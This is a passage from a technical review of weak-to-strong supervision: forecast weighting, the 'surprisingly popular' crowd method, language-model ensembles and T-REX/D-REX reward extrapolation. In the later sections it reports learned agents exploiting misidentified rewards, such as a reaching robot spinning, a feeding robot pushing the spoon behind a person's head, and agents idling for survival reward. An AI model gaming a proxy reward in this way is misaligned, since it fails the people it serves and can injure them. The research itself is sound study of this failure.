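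Removing a shared error requires information from outside the forecasts. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the combined airline forecast tended to miss in the same direction for months at a time. They added half of each month's error to the next month's forecast, and the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103. This correction reduced the error more than combining the forecasts had, but it required learning the true figure every month.

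### Why forecasters usually ban negative weights

In practice, most combination methods require weights that are non-negative and sum to one (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025, *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*). Many forecasters go further and use equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which simple averages have repeatedly matched or beaten weights that should have been better in theory, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle.

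This is largely because forecasters have to estimate the weights from past outcomes. Li and Cai give an exact formula for the added error in a simplified case with normally distributed data. Fitting weights for m supervisors to n true labels by least squares raises the squared error on new questions by a fraction (m − 1)/(n − m), compared with using the best weights. With 30 labels and two supervisors, the increase is 1/28, or about 4 per cent. With 20 supervisors, it is 19/10, so the error almost triples.

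A ban on negative weights limits this damage. Zou and colleagues explain that it has the same effect as lowering the estimated variance of the affected forecast and its covariances with the others. This helps if the high estimates were due to chance. But if the forecasts really are highly correlated, the ban prevents the combination from going past the better one.

Radchenko and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with two forecasts and 30 past observations. In one setting, the best weight on the weaker forecast was −0.29, which gave a mean squared error of 1.107. Estimated weights with a floor of −0.26 did almost as well, with an error of 1.123. The ten settings differed in how strongly each value of the series depended on the last. In seven of them, banning negative weights did worse than estimating the weights with no floor.

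### Do negative weights pay with real data?

Radchenko and colleagues also used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions of inflation, economic growth and unemployment every quarter. The outcome was outside the range of all the forecasts in 83 per cent of quarters for growth one year ahead, 43 per cent for inflation and 37 per cent for unemployment. No convex combination could have been exactly right in those quarters.

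Radchenko and colleagues estimated weights from data going back to 1999 and tested them on 16 quarters from 2014 onwards. The table gives the mean squared error relative to a simple average, so values below 1 are improvements. In the last row, weights can be negative, but their total size is limited. The researchers chose the limit that worked best on the later part of the data available at the time.

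| Weights | Inflation, 1 year | Growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
| No negative weights | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Limited negative weights | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Unrestricted weights did very badly in four of the six cases. Allowing limited negative weights was clearly better than banning them for unemployment, slightly better for growth and no different in practice for inflation. Choosing the limit in hindsight would have reduced the error for one-year unemployment forecasts to 0.20, so the result is sensitive to the limit. The test also covered only sixteen quarters, and its benchmark was the average forecast, not the best individual forecaster.

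Beck, Kozbur and Wolf (2023), in *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest*, tested a similar limit on more data. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 500. Beck and colleagues replaced this simple average with a weighted one. The weights summed to 1 and their absolute values summed to at most 2, so the negative weights could not sum to less than −0.5. For two supervisors, the same limit would mean λ ≤ 1.5.

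With between 200 and 5,000 training examples, the weighted forest beat the standard forest on 13 of 14 data sets, and on the other its error was never more than 6 per cent higher. On two data sets it reduced the root-mean-square error by more than 25 per cent once there were at least 400 examples. Limits of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all did better than a ban on negative weights, and having no limit did worst. But the method did not beat equal weights on time series, possibly because past errors predict future errors poorly when conditions change.

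The clearest evidence that negative weights help comes from weather forecasting. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) combines five global forecasts, three from machine-learning models and two from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A small neural network takes the current state of the atmosphere as input and sets a weight for each forecast at every point on the globe and every lead time up to ten days. It also adds its own correction. The network was trained on forecasts from 2018 and a reconstruction of the actual weather, tuned on 2019 and tested on 2020. TaiJi beat all five of its sources for nearly every variable and lead time.

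The team retrained the network with different restrictions to see how much the negative weights contributed. These are the resulting root-mean-square errors, averaged over all lead times.

| Allowed weights | 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | Temperature at 2 m (K) | North–south wind at 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 293.3 | 1.26 | 3.06 |
| Any positive weight | 287.5 | 1.24 | 3.02 |
| −1 to 1 | 283.3 | 1.21 | 2.95 |
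| Any weight | 279.9 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Any weight, but no added correction | 297.8 | 1.29 | 3.12 |

The first four rows came in the same order for all eight variables. For geopotential, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, removing every restriction reduced the error by 4.6 per cent compared with weights between 0 and 1. When the weights had no upper limit, allowing negative ones reduced the error by 2.6 per cent. Some of this improvement may not be extrapolation as defined here, because the network's weights don't have to sum to one, so it can also scale all the forecasts up or down together.

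The added correction mattered more than the negative weights, since removing it raised the error by 6.4 per cent. It is meant to remove errors that all five sources share. In the version of TaiJi for tropical cyclones, for example, all five sources move the storms too slowly. Two days ahead, their average position was 42 km behind the real storm. TaiJi halved this lag to 21 km by learning a displacement and using weights that need not sum to one.

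In all three studies, true outcomes determined the weights. A developer with only the forecasts would have known how much they disagreed but not how to weight them.

### Judging supervisors by the errors that the student keeps

A student trained on the combined labels may filter out some of the supervisors' errors, as the first section explained. Li and Cai conclude that a developer should choose weights based on the errors that remain.

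Suppose two supervisors make unrelated errors. The first has a mean squared error of 1, and the student picks up all of it. The second has a mean squared error of 4, but most of it follows patterns the student cannot represent, so the student picks up only 0.25. Weights based on the supervisors' own errors would be 0.8 and 0.2, and would add 0.65 to the student's error. Weights based on the errors the student picks up would be 0.2 and 0.8, and would add only 0.20. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between two such additions can be arbitrarily large.

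The correlation condition therefore has to hold for the surviving errors, and the "better" supervisor has to be the one this student learns more from. In the example, a developer who extrapolated away from the less accurate supervisor would move away from the more useful one.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. In a constructed set of supervisors with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure. All their experiments used synthetic data.

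### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai also show that even unlimited unlabelled data can leave the best weights undetermined. In their example, every question has three features, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second.

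The true answer is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The supervisors give the same labels in both worlds, so the student learns the same things from them, even though the supervisors' errors differ.

| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
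| Student trained on an equal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student trained on the best mix | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If supervisor 1 has weight w, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z. In world A the coefficient on u should be ½, so the best w is 5/8. In world B it should be −½, so the best w is 3/8. A developer who uses world A's weights in world B gets a student with an error of 3. Equal weights give an expected error of 2.25 in both worlds, and without true labels no method can guarantee a lower one in both.

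The formula based on the quality gap gives the same answer when applied to the two students. In world A the gap is 8.25 − 4.25 = 4 and the students' average squared difference is 16, so the weight on supervisor 1 is ½ + 4/32 = 5/8. In world B the gap has the opposite sign. When applied to the supervisors' own labels in world A, the formula gives 0.7, so the best labels are not the best ones for training this student.

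On each question, going from world A to world B changes both supervisors' errors by the same amount. The earlier shared error didn't change the best λ because it was unrelated to the difference between the forecasts. This one is related to that difference, so it changes which supervisor is better. The best weights can therefore depend on a shared error even though no weighting removes it.

Both weights are positive in these two worlds, but a small change to the example makes extrapolation necessary. If the true answer is 3u + v in world C and −3u − v in world D, with the same labels as before, the best weights are 5/4 and −1/4 in world C and the reverse in world D. In world C, the student's error is 3 with supervisor 1 alone, and extrapolation reduces it to 2. Extrapolating the wrong way, with world D's weights, gives an error of 38, compared with 11 for an equal mix.

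Knowing which supervisor is better would rule out worlds B and D, but it wouldn't distinguish A from C. Supervisor 1 is better in both, yet the best λ is 5/8 in one and 5/4 in the other. The ranking therefore determines which supervisor to move toward, but not whether to go past that supervisor.

### What a few true labels add

In this example, the developer lacks only one number, the coefficient on u in the true answer. The developer can estimate it by multiplying each true answer by that question's u and averaging the products. In world A, each product is either 1.5 or −0.5, and their average approaches ½. With n true labels, the student's expected error is 2 + 1/n. Four labels give the same expected error as equal weights, and 100 reduce it to 2.01. The same calculation works in the other three worlds.

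More generally, Li and Cai show that the excess error from choosing among weighted sums of m supervisors is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student uses, because the true labels are needed only to estimate the weights. The excess error is smaller if the developer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained, since that can reveal part of the true answer. It is also smaller if there are at least three supervisors and each one's errors are unrelated to what the student learns from the others. In that case, once the developer has used unlabelled data, only one number remains to be estimated, however many supervisors there are.

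A developer with true labels could also ignore the supervisors and train on those labels alone. Li and Cai find that the supervisors are worth using when true labels are few compared with the complexity of what the student has to learn, and when some weighted sum of the supervisors is already close to the truth. As the number of true labels grows, the advantage eventually disappears, because even the best weighted sum still has errors.

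## Questions that most people get wrong: the surprisingly popular answer

When supervisors make random yes/no errors and are right more often than wrong, extrapolation makes a student more confident but leaves its best decisions unchanged. But some questions mislead most people, and on those questions a λ above 1 can change the answer.

Suppose the two supervisors are a large group of experts and a large group of laypeople, and the student learns how often each group gives each answer to a type of question. The experts are the better supervisor because they make fewer errors overall. The last two columns of the table show the error rate of the imaginary group that the student trains to match. If that rate is below 50 per cent, the student's most probable answer is correct.

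| Type of question | Experts' error rate | Laypeople's error rate | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads laypeople more | 60% | 90% | 45% | 30% |
| Misleads both equally | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Misleads experts more | 40% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

On questions that mislead laypeople more, any λ above 4/3 changes the majority answer from wrong to right. If both groups err 70 per cent of the time, no λ helps because they share the error. On questions that mislead experts more, any λ above 1.5 makes the student wrong even though most experts are right.

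The labels don't show which type a question belongs to. If 60 per cent of experts and 90 per cent of laypeople say "yes", λ = 2 gives an imaginary group in which 30 per cent say "yes", so the student answers "no". That is correct if "yes" is a common mistake that experts make less often. But "yes" may be the true answer, in which case 40 per cent of the experts are wrong and only 10 per cent of the laypeople are.

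### Comparing votes with predictions

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that needs only one group of people. Each person answers the question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

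The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state, and they expect almost everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a high share of "yes" votes. The actual share is lower than the average prediction, so "no" wins despite having fewer votes.

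Most people also say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and they are right. Prelec and colleagues built a simple model of each question to show why votes alone can't tell the two cases apart. The average predictions below follow from their figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would say "yes" if "yes" were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say "yes" if "no" were true | 67% | 17% |
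| Actual share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers are opposite. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that no method based only on votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of ideal respondents.

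Their main theorem shows that predictions can supply the missing information. It assumes that everyone starts with the same common knowledge and then receives one private piece of evidence, drawn independently from the same distribution given the correct answer. It also assumes that everyone knows how likely each piece of evidence would be under either answer, reasons correctly about it, and votes for the more probable answer. If the group is infinitely large and some people vote for the wrong answer, the average prediction underestimates the share of votes for the correct one.

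In the proof, a vote for an answer is evidence in its favour, so the answer gets a larger share of the votes when it is true than when it is false. Each person predicts an average of these two shares, weighted by how likely they think each case is. If the answer is correct, its actual share is the higher of the two, so nobody predicts more than that, and anyone who is uncertain predicts less.

When a question has more than two options, several answers can get a larger share of the votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues then use ratios of votes to predictions, and also assume that people who choose an answer believe in it more strongly than people who choose a different one do.

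People who find the prediction too difficult may guess an even split, which does little harm because it only moves the result towards the majority's answer. But if 85 per cent correctly say "yes" and people expect 95 per cent to do so, the method selects "no". This can happen with real respondents, although the theorem rules it out for ideal ones. The method also can't correct for evidence that misleads everyone, since it finds only the answer that the available evidence best supports.

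### Extrapolating from a prediction

The surprisingly popular method resembles extrapolation because it uses a difference instead of a level. Let v be the share of people who give an answer and p the average predicted share. Putting weight λ on the vote and 1 − λ on the prediction gives

λv + (1 − λ)p = p + λ(v − p).

As λ grows, the sign of v − p decides the result, so the method is equivalent to extrapolation with an unlimited λ. In the Philadelphia model, any λ above about 2.2 puts "yes" below 50 per cent.

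The baseline, however, is a prediction about the same people rather than a second supervisor's answers, so the developer doesn't need to know which people are better informed. Contrasting two groups' answers can't correct an error that both groups make equally often, but this method can if people expect the error to be more common than it is.

A numerical version, called pivoting, keeps λ finite. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask people for their own estimate and their prediction of the average estimate. Suppose everyone sees a photograph suggesting that a parcel weighs 10 kg, but it weighs 18 kg. Half have only the photograph, so they estimate 10 kg. The other half also have private evidence that points to 18 kg on average, and they give both sources equal weight, so their estimates average 14 kg. The overall average is 12 kg.

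People without private evidence predict that the average will be 10. People with private evidence know that only half the group has it and that this half also relies partly on the photograph, so they predict 11 on average. The average prediction is therefore 10.5. Moving from 10.5 through 12 with λ = 5 gives 12 + 4 × 1.5 = 18, the true weight.

In general, if a share s of a large group has private evidence and gives it weight w, the exact answer requires λ = 1 + 1/(sw). Since neither s nor w can exceed 1, λ must be at least 2. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" uses λ = 2. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends λ = 3 and proves that this is the largest λ whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the simple average, for any s and w. This result holds only for large groups that fit the model.

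Rilling tested λ = 3 on twelve data sets that included calorie estimates, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball and general knowledge. Setting λ = 3 beat the simple average on all twelve, though two of the differences were not statistically significant, and was the best of seven methods for combining estimates on eight. For calories, it reduced the typical error from 419 to 382. The best λ in hindsight was above 3 on nine of the twelve data sets and above 6 on half of the twelve, so even λ = 3 was usually cautious. Rilling did not test whether these methods beat the best individual.

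### How well it works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested their method on 490 yes/no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The method made 48 per cent fewer errors than the majority on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the method had little opportunity to overrule the majority.

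The art experiment shows how the surprisingly popular method helps when a reasonable shared belief misleads a group. Twenty art professionals and twenty students judged whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. Most people assumed that expensive works were rare, so even professionals hesitated to call a work expensive. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10 per cent chance. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25 per cent of the votes to call a work expensive. It removed the bias and distinguished cheap works from expensive ones about as well as the best individual in each group, so it matched the best supervisor but did not clearly beat it.

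Predictions can also help identify experts. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, 2020) reasoned that people whose own probability differs greatly from their prediction of others' probabilities probably have private information. They weighted each person by that difference, then moved the weighted average further towards 0 or 1. On 500 school science statements, this method scored 6.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than a simple average adjusted in the same way, and 3.4 points higher than a similarly adjusted minimal pivot. It was not the best method on the easiest questions, where most people knew the answer. All the weights were non-negative, so the gain from weighting did not come from extrapolating away from less informed people.

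Predicting future events is a harder test, because there may be nobody who knows the right answer. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies that identified experts either by a knowledge test or by self-ratings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Events | Group | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
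|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 54 | 51 |
| 216 American football games | Students who did well on the test | 59 | 60 |
| 110 US elections | All participants | 79 | 80 |
| 110 US elections | Self-rated experts | 77 | 72 |
| 110 US elections | Participants who did well on the test | 80 | 83 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 66 | 67 |

The surprisingly popular method was slightly better than the majority for people with demonstrated knowledge and worse for football students in general. The differences were small, and a statistical forecasting website did better than the method in all three studies. Rutchick and colleagues describe an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues, which found that the majority did better than the method even among self-rated experts.

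The self-rated election experts were individually right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all participants, but their majority vote was less accurate than the full group's. Group size may explain this. Each person predicted only 25 races, so about seven self-rated experts voted on each race, compared with about 70 people in the full group.

### Language models as the crowd

A group of language models may not contain the informed minority that the method needs. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes/no questions and had them predict how language models would answer. Across four sets of questions, neither the surprisingly popular method nor four other ways of combining answers consistently beat a single answer. On forecasting questions, every method performed at about chance. The models were much better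 at predicting one another's answers than at judging which answers were correct.

The main problem is that the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the majority was often wrong even when another model had the correct answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests using agreement between models as a warning that a question may need further checking.

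Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the surprisingly popular method can do worse than a majority vote when the baseline comes from statistics on the models' answers rather than from their predictions. They calculated how often one model gives an answer when another gives a particular answer, averaged over all questions. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the majority was right on 85.1 per cent of questions and the surprisingly popular answer on 79.9 per cent.

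Ai and colleagues attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people. They also shuffle the answer options and use the same agreement rates for every question, so the baseline can't show that one question, like the Philadelphia question, is unusually misleading. Subtracting the baseline then discounts agreement that is mostly evidence of the truth. Reversing the correction raised accuracy in the simulation to 90.5 per cent, about the same as the best model's 90.3.

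### From quick judgements to slow ones

One person can also provide both weaker and better labels by answering quickly and then again after more thought. If a student could learn how answers change with thinking time, it might predict what people would conclude after thinking for longer than anyone in the training data did.

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried an easier step, predicting people's slow judgements from a training set with many quick judgements and fewer slow ones. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, and could revise it twice. In the first task, they compared quantities by rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third. In the second task, they judged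 statements by US politicians and could search the web, with limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

The team collected about 26,500 judgements. In one condition, they removed 97 per cent of the slow judgements from the training data to imitate a shortage. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the slow judgements, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow judgements kept | Estimation, few kept | Politics, all kept | Politics, few kept |
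|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network that models people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The regression lost little accuracy when most slow judgements were missing, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few. But on the political statements it was barely better than always predicting 50 per cent. Always predicting the truth did worse still, because people's slow judgements were often uncertain or wrong. A student that predicted those judgements perfectly would have learned to reproduce their uncertainty and errors.

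Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, and such a small difference would make extrapolation noisy. They couldn't distinguish most differences in skill between people from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the algorithms had little chance to learn which kinds of question were difficult. The researchers recommended collecting much more data per person and using tasks on which extra work steadily improves the answer. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

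More recent work on medical images also tries to get good labels from less expert people, but by measuring their skill directly. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* uses training images to score each participant, and considers keeping only the best performers, weighting people by their scores, or both. This requires trusted labels for some images, which the surprisingly popular method doesn't need.

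### When more capable judges do worse

Extrapolation assumes that the better supervisor overall is also better on the question at hand. A possible exception comes from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who used 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The smallest of their five models, with 4 billion parameters, was right 27.3 per cent of the time. They report an accuracy of only 5.7 per cent for the set as a whole, although guessing would score 50.

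If 5.7 per cent is the average over the models, the four larger ones were almost never right. If it is the accuracy of their combined vote, the larger models still outvoted the smallest on most of the questions it got right. The size of the difference is uncertain with only 35 questions, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the low score to a systematic attraction to wrong answers. On such questions, a developer who extrapolated from the smallest model towards the larger ones would make the student more confident in those wrong answers.

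## Ranked demonstrations: learning a goal that no demonstrator reached

Supervisors can also teach by demonstrating a task, such as controlling a robot or playing a video game. A student that copies a poor demonstration learns to perform poorly. A student can learn more from several poor demonstrations ranked by quality, because whatever improves from the worst to the best may be worth pursuing further than any demonstrator did.

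The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is behavioural cloning, which trains the student to repeat the demonstrator's action in each situation. If the demonstrator crashes at one bend in five, a perfect clone will too. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, which scores each situation, and then trains the student by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. But the usual methods choose a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so the student can gain little reward by acting differently.

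Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed a way round this, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It fits a reward function that reproduces the ranking of the demonstrations, then trains the student to maximise that reward.

### From a ranking to a reward

In T-REX, a neural network gives a reward to each moment of a demonstration. If R_i is the total for demonstration i, the estimated probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

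P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the pairs in which j ranks above i. (Developers use the same kind of loss to train language models on people's preferences.)

In an invented example, three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with faster runs ranked higher, and the reward is w × speed. The loss is 4.75 at w = −1, 2.08 at w = 0 and 0.75 at w = 1, so training makes w positive. The reward then keeps rising above 3 metres per second, and the student learns to run as fast as its body allows. If that is 10 metres per second, the student has reached λ = 8 on the line through the two best demonstrations, since 8 × 3 − 7 × 2 = 10. Nobody chose this value of λ, which depends on how far the robot's physical limits let the student go in the direction set by the ranking.

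Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of short clips, each given the rank of its demonstration. In most of the Atari experiments, the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This encourages rewards that grow as the game progresses, an assumption about the task that doesn't come from the ranking.

### Robots and Atari games

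The main demonstrations came from agents that were partway through reinforcement learning on each task. Brown and colleagues saved copies of the agents at regular intervals, recorded how each copy performed and ranked the recordings by their true scores. The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled. GAIL is an imitation method that trains the student until a second network can't distinguish the student's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

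| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
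| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

With nine bad demonstrations, T-REX trained a Hopper agent that performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. On Ant, better demonstrations made little difference to T-REX's performance, which ended far below that of the best demonstration.

Each Atari game had 12 demonstrations, and the students couldn't see the score. The researchers also tested the learned reward directly by comparing it with the true score on games played much better than any demonstration.

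| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | Did the learned reward track the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | Yes |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | Weakly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | Weakly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | Weakly |

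T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games, though each score is the best of three training runs. A high score doesn't prove that the student learned the right goal. On Q\*bert, the learned reward function extrapolated poorly, but the student happened to find a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstrator had done. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

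T-REX tolerated some ranking errors, including about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order on Hopper. When crowd workers ranked the Atari recordings, they agreed with the true order on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five games. On Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, its score fell from 587 to almost zero.

Ranking the robot recordings by when the learning agent made them, rather than by score, worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. But that agent was learning from the true reward, so its progress over time contained information about the goal.

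### Making worse demonstrations on purpose

A developer may have only one demonstrator, or several of similar quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, dealt with this by generating worse demonstrations. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone take a growing share of random actions. It ranks the results on the assumption that more randomness means worse performance, and passes them to T-REX. Simulation extrapolation also adds noise to a real supervisor to find the direction of improvement.

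The noise disrupts whatever the demonstrator does consistently, whether or not it helps. If a driver always brakes too late at the same bend, random actions make the late braking rarer, so it appears more often in the higher-ranked recordings. The learned reward may then encourage it.

Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let J\* be the best possible total reward and J_D the average total of the demonstrations, both measured by the true reward. The student is certain to beat that average if

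J\* − J_D > d + 2ε / (1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and d is the largest difference, for any feature, between the student's total and an optimal player's. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200ε. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 100. With an error of 0.01, the demonstrations must then fall short of the optimum by more than 2, even if d is zero. With an error of 0.5, they would have to fall short by more than 100, which is impossible. A developer can't check the condition in advance, because ε covers situations that no demonstrator reached and d depends on how the student turns out.

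D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. With a single demonstration, it raised HalfCheetah's score from 188 to 973. On the Atari games, which had ten demonstrations each, the researchers also trained a control student in the same way but gave it a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed alive.

| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | Reward for staying alive | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
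| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −5 | −10 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 624 | 1,123 |

The student rewarded for staying alive beat the best demonstration on three games without learning anything from the demonstrators. On Beam Rider, it achieved about two-thirds of D-REX's gain. T-REX and D-REX also let the student practise for 50 million frames, so comparing them only with cloning overstates how much the ranking helps. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that the ranking helps, because a student can survive in those games by doing nothing.

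Some D-REX students also sat idle at the start screen, collecting a small reward for staying alive. The researchers prevented this by adding four recordings of an idle player and ranking them last, a fix that required some knowledge of the task.

### Rewards that fit the ranking but miss the goal

Many reward functions can fit the same ranking. The reward −(speed − 2.6)² also puts the three running speeds in the correct order, but it is highest at 2.6 metres per second, so the student would run more slowly than the best demonstrator. A reward for motor temperature would fit too if the motors got hotter at higher speeds, but the student might then push against a wall to heat its motors.

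More comparisons help only if they distinguish between these possibilities. The D-REX paper shows that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven would eliminate 99 per cent of them. But if speed and temperature rise together in every recording, no number of comparisons between those recordings will distinguish their effects.

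Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this happens even with many correctly ranked pairs. They added different amounts of noise to an expert agent, as D-REX does to a clone, and used the true reward to rank 52,326 pairs of recordings. Some recordings showed the expert without noise. The table compares a student trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

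| Simulated task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing student above the successful one, so the reward was at fault, not the student's training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because high speed correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes kept going until the spoon was behind the person's head. In most recordings the spoon approached the face from the front, so the network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, instead of a smaller absolute distance.

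The failure did not show in the accuracy figures because the new pairs came from the same range of behaviour as the training pairs. Developers had the same problem when they used held-out data from the training environments to choose β for V-REx. Occasional errors in the ranking made the students much worse while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the student for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the student exploited the penalty as well and did even worse.

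HalfCheetah was a partial exception, because with at least 7,140 pairs the learned reward no longer clearly gave the worse student a higher score. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly. This may also explain why HalfCheetah was one of T-REX's successes. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

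### Keeping many possible rewards

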